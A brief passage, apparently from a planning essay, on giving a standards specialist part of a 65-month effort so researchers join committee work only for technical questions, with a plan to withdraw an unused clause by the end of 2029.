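About 10 of the 65 months should go to a standards specialist who attends the meetings and reads the drafts, so that researchers join only when the committee has a technical question. Cihon's reply recommends this arrangement to AI companies to protect researchers' time. If no company, auditor or committee is using the procedure by the last stopping point, at the end of 2029, the specialist tells the working group that nobody will maintain it and proposes through her national body that the committee remove the clause at the review.
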